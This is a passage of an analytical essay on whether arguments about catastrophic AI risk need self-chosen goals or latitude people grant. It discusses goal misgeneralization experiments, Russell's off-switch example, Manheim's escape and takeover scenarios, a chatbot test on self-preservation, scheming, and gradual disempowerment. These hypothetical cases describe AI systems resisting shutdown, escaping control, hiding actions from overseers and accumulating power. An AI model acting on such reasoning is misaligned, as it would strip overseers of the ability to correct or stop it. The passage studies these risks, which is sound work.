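The programmers wanted the agent to reach doors. But all the doors in the training mazes are red, so an agent that pursues red objects gets the same reward, and training doesn't favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may navigate skillfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. OpenAI describes the same kind of failure when it admits that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

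"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this only as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers (trained models that are themselves optimizers) are very poorly understood, and that it is unclear whether a system needs internal search to have a coherent objective.

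Whether a system searches for plans can make a practical difference. The cloud agent might spare its own machine out of habit, because the machine it ran on in training was never on the list of candidates for shutdown. If someone else scheduled its machine for shutdown, the agent might then do nothing. An agent that searched for plans to stay on would look for another way to do so. Both agents would have a trained-in objective in the broad sense, and they would look the same in ordinary use.

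Experiments have mostly tested whether a trained agent will competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This is a simpler question that doesn't require looking inside the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues studied it with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, the experimenters moved it to a random place that the agent could reach.

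The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a failure of skill, where the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either one. The agent could still play, but it had learned to reach the end when the designers wanted it to get the coin. It had this objective before anyone could have decided how much autonomy to give it.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. In a later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent that runs to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it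 would have. So the coin may have influenced the agents' behavior, but only slightly.

The failure is easy to prevent in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels reduced it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was. But the experimenters knew in advance which two goals they had to separate. Developers who train a language model on a huge range of tasks have no complete list of the goals that coincide in those tasks.

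Another approach is to change what training optimizes. Suppose the coin is away from the end in only one training level out of 10,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses almost nothing on average, so ordinary training barely corrects it. But on that one level the agent has a large regret, which is the difference between the best result it could get and the result it actually gets. Training to keep the worst-case regret low therefore gives the rare level much more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average result but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. Presumably this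 approach also works only if the intended goal and the accidental one diverge in some training levels.

The most detailed follow-up is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects with a particular color and shape. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

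Training had never required the agents to choose between objects in this way, so they might have chosen erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices from

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near one. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores would fit its choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs that Brown and Young had held back. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent even where training had not determined them.

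After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal had none of them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For instance, an agent that learned to reach red crosses and then black crosses would tend to care strongly about crosses and little about black. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change the final preferences.

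Companies also train language models in several stages, and often rely on later stages to shape the model's aims. If the same pattern holds for these models, late training to have no objectives beyond following instructions might leave earlier objectives partly in place. But Brown and Young deliberately used a toy setting, with small networks that see a maze as an image. Their results don't show that language models behave the same way, which would have to be tested on language models themselves.

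### Whether an AI system could choose its own final goal

Engineers usually call a system autonomous if it can work out how to achieve its goal without human guidance, and they treat the goal as fixed. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, contrasts this with the word's meaning in philosophy, where Kant used it for the capacity to "give oneself the law". An agent with full autonomy in this sense chooses its own final goal.

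According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Omohundro and Bostrom, think that an artificial agent can't rationally change its own final goal, because the change would be counterproductive by the standard of that goal. Suppose the cloud agent's final goal really were a low bill, and it considered replacing that goal with lower electricity use. It would predict that its future self would pay extra for efficient machines. Because it judges the change by its effect on the bill, it would reject it. For the same reason, it would have grounds to resist if the manager tried to make the change.

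This argument assumes that the agent has a definite final goal and evaluates every change by it, and it applies only to changes that the agent chooses. An agent that would never decide to abandon its goal could still lose it through further training or bad notes, so the argument is compatible with goal drift.

Totschnig disputes the assumption about goals, arguing that an AI system with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as it develops. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone can build such a system today. Pär Segerdahl, a researcher at the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, discussed the published article on The Ethics Blog. He considers its most important point to be that a goal loses its meaning outside its domain. For example, a self-driving car's goal of taking its user safely to a destination means nothing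 outside road traffic. A system that came to understand the world in general would therefore need to reconsider its goal.

The point is convincing for the car but less so for the standard example of an AI system that turns the universe into paper clips. That system could still count paper clips on the moon, so its goal would still make sense there. Even when a goal does stop making sense, the system might reinterpret it rather than choose a new one. If the provider abolished monthly bills and sold computing power by annual auction, the cloud agent would have to decide what "keep the bill under $40,000" now meant. It would probably settle on a spending limit, which would still be the manager's goal in a new form.

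Segerdahl accepts the point about domains and thinks it helps people assess the risks of AI more realistically. But he objects that, while the scenarios Totschnig criticizes project an image of today's specialized machines onto future AI, Totschnig instead projects an image of human beings, who reflect on their aims and revise them. Segerdahl asks whether it is sensible at all to look for the right human self-image to project onto AI, though he offers this as an impression and admits that he may be wrong about the debate. His objection weakens the case for expecting an AI system to revise its final goal merely because humans do, but it doesn't show that a system couldn't.

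The regress of motivations also applies here. To decide that electricity use matters more than the bill, the cloud agent would need a standard for comparing them, which it would have acquired somewhere, most likely in training. A self-chosen final goal would differ from a trained-in objective because the agent had reflected on it, but that reflection would still start from values the agent hadn't chosen.

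### Classifying agents by who has authority over them

Because origins are so hard to establish, one could try to classify agents without them. Ferreira does this with the idea of a mandate, a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. That person, the principal, creates the mandate and can revoke it. Writing J for the mandate at a given time, Ferreira calls an agent

delegated if J ≠ ∅, and autonomous if J = ∅.

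An autonomous agent may have generated its own goals, had them from the start, or received them from someone who then gave up all authority over how it pursues them. A self-driving car, though usually called autonomous, is a delegated agent because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A coding agent that works on a developer's task is also delegated.

By this test, the cloud agent is delegated in every row of the table, even the one where it chooses its own final goal, as long as the manager can still revoke its mandate. If the firm closes and leaves the agent running on prepaid credit, with nobody entitled to give it new instructions, the agent becomes autonomous, even though its only goal is still the $40,000 limit the manager typed in. The cloud provider might be able to switch off the machine, but Ferreira treats the power to shut an agent down as part of ownership,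 separate from authority over what the agent does.

Ownership and authority aren't always easy to tell apart. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, which Ferreira says has its own goals and answers to nobody. But the researchers who run such a program usually choose its reward and can change it. Ferreira also says that an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to override them is a principal, which seems to describe those researchers quite well.

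The scheme helps assign responsibility for the agent's behavior to the principal while a mandate is in force and to the owner when there is none. Ferreira therefore wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down by means outside the learned system. The scheme can also measure the effects of an unassigned objective without identifying its origin. Ferreira defines "agency loss" as the value of the best behavior the mandate allows minus the value of what the agent did, both judged by the mandate. If the cloud agent keeps an unneeded machine on because it runs there, the extra cost counts as a loss whether the cause is training, drift or a misread instruction.

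But formal authority doesn't guarantee control. Suppose the manager revokes the mandate and the agent keeps cutting costs. Under Ferreira's definition, the agent has changed from delegated to autonomous, though nothing inside it has changed. The manager would want to know whether the agent will stop before she revokes the mandate, and she can't infer this from its classification as delegated.

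## Does the risk argument need goals the system chose for itself?

Of the five origins, sceptics about catastrophic risk usually attack the self-chosen goal. They argue that a machine with no aims of its own threatens nobody, however intelligent it is, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce aims. If they are right and the risk argument depends on systems choosing their own final goals, the argument fails at step 2.

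### The case that intelligence isn't autonomy

In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, responded to warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He argued that such fears came from a single mistake, equating intelligence with autonomy, which leads people to assume that a smart computer will have its own will and create its own goals. Computer viruses run by themselves without being intelligent. A calculator never starts a calculation for its own purposes, and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had no wish to try another show. In a 2017 lecture, Etzioni said the same of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. He suggested that people expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because the intelligence they know is human, and humans have both.

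UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Etzioni's remark that the programs of the day couldn't pass fourth-grade science tests. That part of the essay is now out of date, but his main point doesn't depend on it, since a program that passed every test might still have no goals of its own.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses evolution to explain why people expect otherwise. Natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning evolved together with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," so a system that engineers designed need not have these goals.

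The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, make a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone. LeCun later told the *Financial Times*, according to Business Insider, that even among humans, intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate.

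This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a machine will want power merely because it is smart. It also explains some of the evidence people cite for a will to survive in current models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a test that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton summed up by saying that AI systems "want to survive like we do". The researchers had instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then let it learn that its company was shutting it down because the company had dropped that aim. The chatbot's instructions therefore gave it a reason to survive. When the magazine's reporter asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he talked about the subgoals that an intelligent agent can create.

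The reporter and Hinton could both be right. A chatbot without a survival instinct could still protect itself in order to go on promoting renewable energy.

Some philosophers who take the danger seriously also tie it to self-generated goals. Michael Wheeler, in his handbook chapter *Autonomy*, starts from the intuition that an AI system poses this kind of threat only if it is a fully autonomous agent. He takes three measures of autonomy from Margaret Boden: how far a system's own experience shapes the mechanisms that direct its behavior, how far those mechanisms emerge from within the system, and how far it can reflect on and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. He suggests that a superintelligence would need these capacities for the catastrophe to look plausible. The risk argument would then depend on hard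 questions about selfhood and perhaps consciousness.

### The reply that an assigned goal is enough

Bostrom gives the best-known reply in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and he accepts most of what Etzioni and Pinker say about intelligence. Like them, he warns against assuming that machines have human drives. His "orthogonality thesis" is that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whatever those ends are.

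Zador and LeCun infer from this independence that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Bostrom points out that intelligence can equally well serve a goal such as counting the grains of sand on an island, which leaves out everything people care about. He thinks an AI system with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

Bostrom then makes the argument behind step 3, that an agent can have a reason to survive even if it does not value survival itself. He dislikes calling such subgoals "drives", since most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

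Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued most directly that the risk doesn't depend on machines generating their own goals. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. He expects that if machines ever take control, they will do so in pursuit of fixed objectives "that we ourselves have inserted". In his account, no consciousness has to emerge and generate new objectives, because a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly are enough.

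Russell's standard example, which he uses in his book *Human Compatible*, is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. As *You Can’t Fetch the Coffee If You’re Dead* summarizes it, the goal of serving coffee contains an implicit subgoal of not being switched off, and the surest way to achieve that is to disable the off-switch. The reasoning takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and a person will switch it off on the way with probability p. Its expected reward is

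1 − p if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it disables the switch at no cost.

However small p is, disabling the switch is better. Russell used a version of this example in a 2019 public exchange with LeCun and Zador to show that self-protection can follow from an assigned goal without any built-in instinct or desire for power.

Zador objected that interfering with people is risky because they may retaliate. If interference has an expected loss c, the robot gains from it only when p is greater than c. LeCun added that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and that engineers could correct the objective when problems appeared. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, and cited Facebook, which used to maximize clicks. LeCun thought this example supported his view, because Facebook had noticed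 the problem and changed the objective.

Russell's example shows that a system can have a reason to resist people without having chosen its goal, which is enough to answer Etzioni. It does not show that catastrophe would follow. Whether the system would act on that reason depends on the drawbacks of resisting, the safeguards and how much else its objective includes.

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied to a later article by Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They said that the risk lies in deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and doesn't require "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". In his published response, Etzioni welcomed their agreement on avoiding personal attacks, on using data and on the media's misrepresentation of Bostrom. He said that they still differed on many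 details of the arguments, but he didn't address their point about the source of the risk.

### The five steps with an assigned goal

We can test the reply by putting an assigned goal into each step of the risk argument. Suppose a much more capable version of the cloud agent, used across a large company, has only the goal its manager typed in.

Step 1, on capable planning, does not change, because an agent needs the same skill to plan for someone else's goal as for its own. People also have an obvious reason to want agents that plan well for the goals they assign.

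Step 2 is the claim that some systems pursue objectives people do not endorse. This can be true in two ways even when a person assigned the goal. The manager might endorse "keep the bill under $40,000" with many unstated exceptions, while the agent pursues the literal instruction without them. This case depends on the agent missing or ignoring what she meant. Or she might assign a goal that she endorses but everyone else has reason to fear.

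Step 3, on the usefulness of power, depends on what the goal is and how much the agent will do to achieve it. Keeping a bill low for one month gives the agent little reason to acquire anything. Keeping it low indefinitely, with as much certainty as possible, gives it more reason to, because the manager might be replaced or the provider might raise its prices. Assigned goals can be this open-ended, so the step holds for some of them and fails for many ordinary ones, as it would for goals the system chose for itself.

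Step 4 is that the systems are in a position to act. This depends on access, so the source of the goal doesn't change what they could do. In practice, an assigned goal may make the step easier to satisfy, because people who assign a goal usually also provide the tools for it.

In step 5, people fail to correct the systems. An assigned goal could help here because the person who gave it is known and can withdraw it. This works only if the agent's pursuit of the goal depends on her still wanting it. A coffee robot with a fixed objective would instead treat her change of mind as an obstacle.

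Every step of the argument can hold with a goal that somebody assigned, so the argument requires neither self-chosen final goals nor Wheeler's conditions. This doesn't make the conclusion likely, because steps 2 and 5 hold only if the agent pursues the goal as worded rather than as intended, and continues when the person who assigned it objects.

### Manheim's four scenarios

David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, goes further and doubts that it matters much whose goals they are. He describes four scenarios set in 2028.

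| What happens | Latitude | Origin of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A financial firm's trading model profits by exploiting customers' orders and inside information | Unrestricted access to the market and access to much of the firm's data, with at most occasional reviews | The firm assigned it: trade profitably with the allotted funds |
| A criminal group's system has a person abducted to test a kidnapping plan | The group told it to present the plan first, but gave it tools to act | The group assigned the main goal, and the system set the trial run as a subgoal |
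| A laboratory's model escapes after testers ask it to build an autonomous version of itself | The testers meant to keep it isolated | The testers assigned the task, and text from training supplied an idea of what an autonomous AI would do |
| A system told to choose its own goals gains control of almost all capital assets | Wide at the start and almost unlimited once its builders lose track of it | The system chose its goals because its builders told it to |

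In the first scenario, nobody at the firm realizes what the model is doing. In the second, the group decides that the plan is too risky and shuts the system down, unaware that its victim is still locked in a room. In the third, the system learns that people consider autonomous AI dangerous and illegal, concludes that it must be malevolent, and starts planning for its own survival. In the fourth, the system contacts its builders less and less until they no longer know how to send it instructions, but they are receiving large dividends and don't complain.

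Manheim observes that all four systems are following instructions in some sense. He concludes that discussions of whether AI systems will have their own goals are often confused and at best marginally relevant to risk. A system that is less of an agent isn't necessarily less dangerous, and the usual mixture of careless use, misuse and goals that generalize badly can give a system enough autonomy to cause a disaster.

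The harm in these cases doesn't require a machine to choose its own goals. The trading example also shows why "it was only following instructions" is a poor defense, since the firm never told the model to obey securities law in a way that affected its actual strategies.

But Manheim starts every scenario with an instruction, so the scenarios can't show how much danger would come from objectives that no instruction mentions. The third scenario is also a less clear case of following orders than he suggests. The testers asked for an autonomous version of the system, but they didn't ask for malevolence or a drive to survive, which came from training. If the model had learned from different text, the same instruction might have produced a harmless program.

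The scenarios also differ in scale. The trading fraud and the abduction are serious but limited, and the group could stop the second system by switching it off. Humanity loses control only in the fourth scenario, where the goals no longer depend on anyone's instructions, though the third is heading the same way. This pattern partly reflects how Manheim wrote the scenarios, and an assigned goal could also lead to a very large disaster. Still, his examples give some reason to think that a goal's origin affects how far the harm can spread and whether anyone can stop it. "Marginally relevant" seems too dismissive on those two points, although it seems right about whether a system can do harm at all.

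### Understanding a request and acting on it

Sceptics reply to Bostrom and Russell that a machine capable of taking over the world would surely be able to understand what people mean. Pinker mocks the idea of a system brilliant enough to rewire human brains that still causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and balancing conflicting goals, and that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "grab the waiter" by picking the man up.

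Pinker wrote this before today's language models existed, and they strengthen his point. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing, in which people constantly leave things unsaid and rely on others to fill them in. If the finance manager asks a good model whether "keep the bill under $40,000" allows it to delete the customer database, the answer will usually be no, with an explanation. These models bear little resemblance to an agent that knows everything about the world except what its user meant.

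The literal-minded optimizer is therefore a weak basis for step 2 if the agent is a language model. The agent will still sometimes misunderstand the manager, especially when she is unsure what she wants, but this should happen less often as models improve. An agent that cares about getting her wishes right would also accept correction when it misunderstands her.

However, an agent can understand an intention without being motivated to fulfil it. A swindler can understand his victim's wishes and use that understanding against her. Similarly, the cloud agent might understand the manager's intentions well enough to predict which shutdowns she would object to, and then either avoid them or schedule them for when she is asleep.

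Pinker argues that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. By the same reasoning, a machine could be smart enough to know what the manager wants without wanting to do it. He can't use his argument to dismiss a machine's will to power and then rely on intelligence alone to make the machine considerate. Bostrom supports the separation of intelligence and motivation with David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire. He adds that his thesis doesn't need Hume to be right, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them.

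A defender of Pinker could answer that developers reward models for acting on what users mean, not just for understanding it, so the understanding and the motivation should develop together. That is a reasonable expectation for ordinary requests, and it is probably why current models are useful. But it depends on what training produces, and intelligence doesn't guarantee it. An agent can earn the same rewards by caring about what its user wants, what its evaluators will approve, or something else that coincided with both in training.

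### From assigned goals to trained-in objectives

If models usually understand requests, step 2 depends less on goals that people stated badly and more on objectives that models acquired in training. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's "design objectives", which its developers selected or designed it to do well at, from the goals the system itself has. Insects help maintain complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, without having that as a goal. A model could likewise do well at following instructions without having that as its goal.

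Ngo then lists six traits a system needs to have goals in a way that could matter for risk. The system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers a wide range of plans, including long ones, and chooses between them by their outcomes. When choosing, it considers effects over large distances and long periods. Its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best, and it adapts the plan when circumstances change. Each trait comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them, and the cloud agent has several to some extent, though its goal is small in scale because it concerns one firm's monthly bill.

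The six traits don't include reflecting on one's final goals or having chosen them. An agent could have all six while pursuing an aim that training gave it by accident. Its goals can also expand beyond the scale at which it learned them. In Ngo's example, developers always reward an agent for accumulating resources during training, and it comes to want as many resources as possible. Similarly, humans evolved in small groups, but some now try to influence the whole world.

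Part of Ngo's account supports Etzioni. Ngo thinks agency is a set of capabilities that develops only if training selects for it, so a very intelligent system might answer questions nobody else can and still have almost none of the six traits. He also says the reasoning behind step 3 applies only to agents that have goals large enough to benefit from power and that will pursue power even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes. An AI system with small-scale goals, or a firm goal of remaining subordinate to people, might never seek power.

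Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets a similar standard with fewer parts. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and carries them out. Carlsmith also requires "strategic awareness", meaning that those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people with reasonable accuracy. His argument depends on whether such systems seek power in unintended ways "because of problems with their objectives". This wording covers a badly assigned goal, an objective learned in training and a goal the system chose for itself.

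In his later work on scheming (AI systems hiding their aims to gain power), Carlsmith asks only whether treating a system as though it pursues goals predicts its behavior well. By that standard, someone can worry about the cloud agent without settling whether it really wants anything. Carlsmith warns that unclear abstractions of this kind are among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. The warning is fair, because "it acts as if it wants to stay on" describes both a cloud agent that leaves its machine running out of habit and one that searches for ways to stay on.

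This shift makes the risk argument harder to prove. Russell's version needed little evidence beyond the familiar fact that people can't write down everything they care about. The version with trained-in objectives depends on the empirical claim that training will leave capable agents with objectives that conflict with what people want, are large enough in scale, and survive later training. The experiments with small game-playing agents show that unintended objectives can arise, but not that language models will have objectives on the scale that Ngo's account of step 3 requires. A sceptic can therefore accept that Etzioni's objection fails as he stated it and still doubt step 2.

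Assigned goals still pose some risk. A government or a criminal could give an agent a destructive goal, and an agent that understood the goal exactly would be more dangerous than one that misunderstood it.

### What the origin of a goal changes

The argument doesn't need self-chosen goals, but a goal's origin still matters in practice, partly because it affects whether the goal ends with the task. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself and its owner can turn it off. That is true of a goal with an end, but a standing goal such as a monthly budget gives the agent a reason to keep running every month. An objective acquired in training usually has no end date, because nobody thought to give it one. The cloud agent's tendency to spare its own machine would continue into its next job, even if that job had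 nothing to do with bills.

Assigned and trained-in goals also differ in how easily someone can withdraw them. A manager can cancel an assigned goal with a sentence if the agent holds it only because she does. A trained-in objective doesn't depend on her instructions, so she would have to retrain or replace the model. A capable agent might resist that, because it would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as when new goals would make the agent a more trustworthy partner in a bargain.

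Russell proposes to make withdrawal easier by changing how machines hold assigned goals. In his alternative to the standard model, the machine's job is to satisfy human preferences, and it is uncertain what they are. Suppose the cloud agent is considering a shutdown that would save $300 if the machine is idle and cost $900 if a customer needs it, and it puts the chance that the machine is idle at 70%. Its options are worth

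- acting without asking: 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 900 = −60,
- doing nothing: 0,
- proposing the shutdown and letting the manager stop it: 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 0 = 210.

The agent does best by leaving the manager in control, because her decision carries information that it lacks. In general, if U is the uncertain value of an action to her, and she knows U and chooses accordingly, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

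so letting her decide is never worse on average than deciding for her. The same reasoning gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. It weakens if the manager often judges badly, and the advantage vanishes once the agent is certain what she wants. It also assumes that developers can get a machine to hold its goal in this way, which the possibility of trained-in objectives puts in doubt.

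Origin also affects whether copies share the goal. If a thousand firms run the same model, each manager gives her own agent a different budget, so a mistake in one instruction affects one firm. Goal drift in one agent's notes also usually stays with that agent. A trained-in objective is part of the model, so all thousand agents could have it, and a situation that triggers it in one could trigger it in many. Bostrom notes that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving any particular copy may matter little to them as long as the goal continues. Switching off one firm's cloud agent would not remove the objective from the other 999.

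Finally, a goal's origin helps determine whether a harm is misuse or an accident, and who is responsible for it. The criminal group in Manheim's second scenario intended a kidnapping but not the one that happened, which makes the case an accident in the course of misuse. His trading firm intended no crime. Manheim thinks it would probably escape criminal conviction, because prosecutors would have to show willfulness, but that it was almost certainly negligent. If the cloud agents at a thousand firms all caused damage because of the same trained-in objective, none of the managers would have asked for anything improper, and attention would turn to the model's developer. The developer could reply that it hadn't intended the objective either, and that the managers had chosen how much the agents could do without asking.

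## Does the risk argument need latitude granted by people?

The objective trained into the thousand managers' agents could have done little damage without the latitude the managers granted. Latitude bears most directly on steps 4 and 5 of the risk argument, but some writers think people could bring about a disaster just by granting too much of it, whatever objectives the systems have. However, in two incidents in July 2026, agents did things that nobody had meant to permit. If agents can take latitude they weren't given, people can't protect themselves just by declining to grant it.

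### Handing control to one agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control people cede to an AI agent, the more risks arise. Their scale ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model picks between paths a developer wrote, then chooses how to use tools, then decides whether to keep going. At the top, it writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues consider the system, not a person, to be in control.

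They then examine fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy improves efficiency if the agent is accurate, but leaves people more mistakes to fix if it isn't. They conclude that safety and security risks grow with autonomy. Steps that look safe individually can combine to cause harm. Developers can control which code an agent uses at the four lower levels of autonomy, but they can't foresee what code a top-level agent will write. None of this requires the agent to have a goal of its own, since a wrong figure early in a long task could be enough to cause harm.

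Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only when they compared different warning systems. The case is a good reason to keep a person at step 5 when a decision could start a war, but it gives much less guidance on agents that manage cloud bills.

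The top level of the scale also doesn't correspond well to danger. An agent that writes a ten-line script to sort invoices is at the top, and can be two levels above one with a ready-made tool for deleting the firm's backups. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". This definition is easier to defend, but under it the danger depends mainly on what the constraints allow.

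Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) attributes the danger of AI to obedience. The title refers to HAL 9000, the film computer that kills its crew to protect its mission. The essay's real examples include trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash in pursuit of speed and profit, and a YouTube recommender that promoted controversy because it kept people watching. Its imagined agents, such as one that fights poverty by eliminating the poor, are less persuasive, because a good language model would understand that nobody meant that. The trading algorithms, however, could do harm without misunderstanding anyone, because people had let them place orders without approval.

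The Brookings essay also claims that AI agents decide too fast for human oversight. The financial circuit breakers it discusses suggest a partial answer, since an automatic halt doesn't need a person to react in time. The essay objects that an agent could learn to avoid triggering the halt. If so, the danger would no longer come only from latitude that people had granted.

### Handing control over across a society

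A single agent's mistakes would rarely amount to a catastrophe. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how many systems together might cause one, even if each pursues a goal that people gave it. The first part of the essay distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. For example, trial and error can show which messages persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not how to help them work out whether that candidate would lead to the kind of society they want. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue measurable goals, so people will use measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as reported crimes in place of crime.

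For a while, people notice when a stand-in fails and improve it. As the systems grow more complex, improving the stand-ins becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that work to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. On a small scale, the finance manager who judges her agent by the bill may not notice that engineers now wait twenty minutes every morning for their machines to start. If the firm then uses a second agent to keep complaints down, she may never hear about the delay.

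Human institutions also pursue bad measures, and most survive. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an online reply to the essay, therefore summarizes the argument as requiring a much larger gap between easy and hard goals for machine learning than for people and their institutions. The reply expresses doubt that this scenario is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't call its objections decisive. One reason to expect a larger gap is that employees often ignore a bad target when following it would be absurd, while an agent trained to hit the target might follow it anyway.

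Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do most of the work, people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

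Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep the process going, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose out to firms that hand over more control. People might stay rich for a long time while losing their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably. Neither outcome requires an AI system to plan a takeover. Humanity could lose control of its future even if every agent did exactly what its manager wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

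The theory identifies a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how likely the process is to reach its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. A gradual process leaves years in which governments could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power can buy political influence, so the institutions that might intervene would be weakening at the same time. They also say that people find it hard to see how much depends on human participation because they have never lived without it. That is a fair point, but it also means nobody has observed what happens when participation ends.

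These four arguments use different parts of the risk argument.

| Argument | Steps it uses | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Mainly 4 and 5 | Errors and misuse that spread through an agent's actions |
| Brookings | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Assigned goals that systems pursue too literally |
| Christiano, part one | 1, 2, 4 and 5, with a weak form of 3 | Measurable stand-ins for what people want |
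| Kulveit and colleagues | 1, 4 and 5 | Markets and states that no longer depend on people |

Christiano makes only weak use of step 3, because the systems he describes resist reform collectively, as a side effect of pursuing many simple goals. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, step 2 applies more to markets and states than to AI systems. Delegation can therefore support an argument for catastrophe without any system having an objective of its own, but Mitchell and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues largely replace the five-step argument with different ones. A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against another. For example, an off-switch on every agent would help with Mitchell and colleagues' worry, but not if competition stops firms from using it.

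### How small error rates add up

Some simple arithmetic shows why the amount of delegation matters even if an agent has no bad objective. Suppose each action is harmful with probability p, and review catches a share c of the harmful actions before they take effect. The chance that any one action is harmful and gets through is then p(1 − c). Over n actions, the chance of at least one uncaught harm is

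1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n.

Take an invented agent that makes one harmful choice in a thousand, so p = 0.001.

| | 50 actions | 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Review catches 90% of harmful actions | 0.5% | 39% |
| Nobody reviews the actions | 4.9% | 99% |

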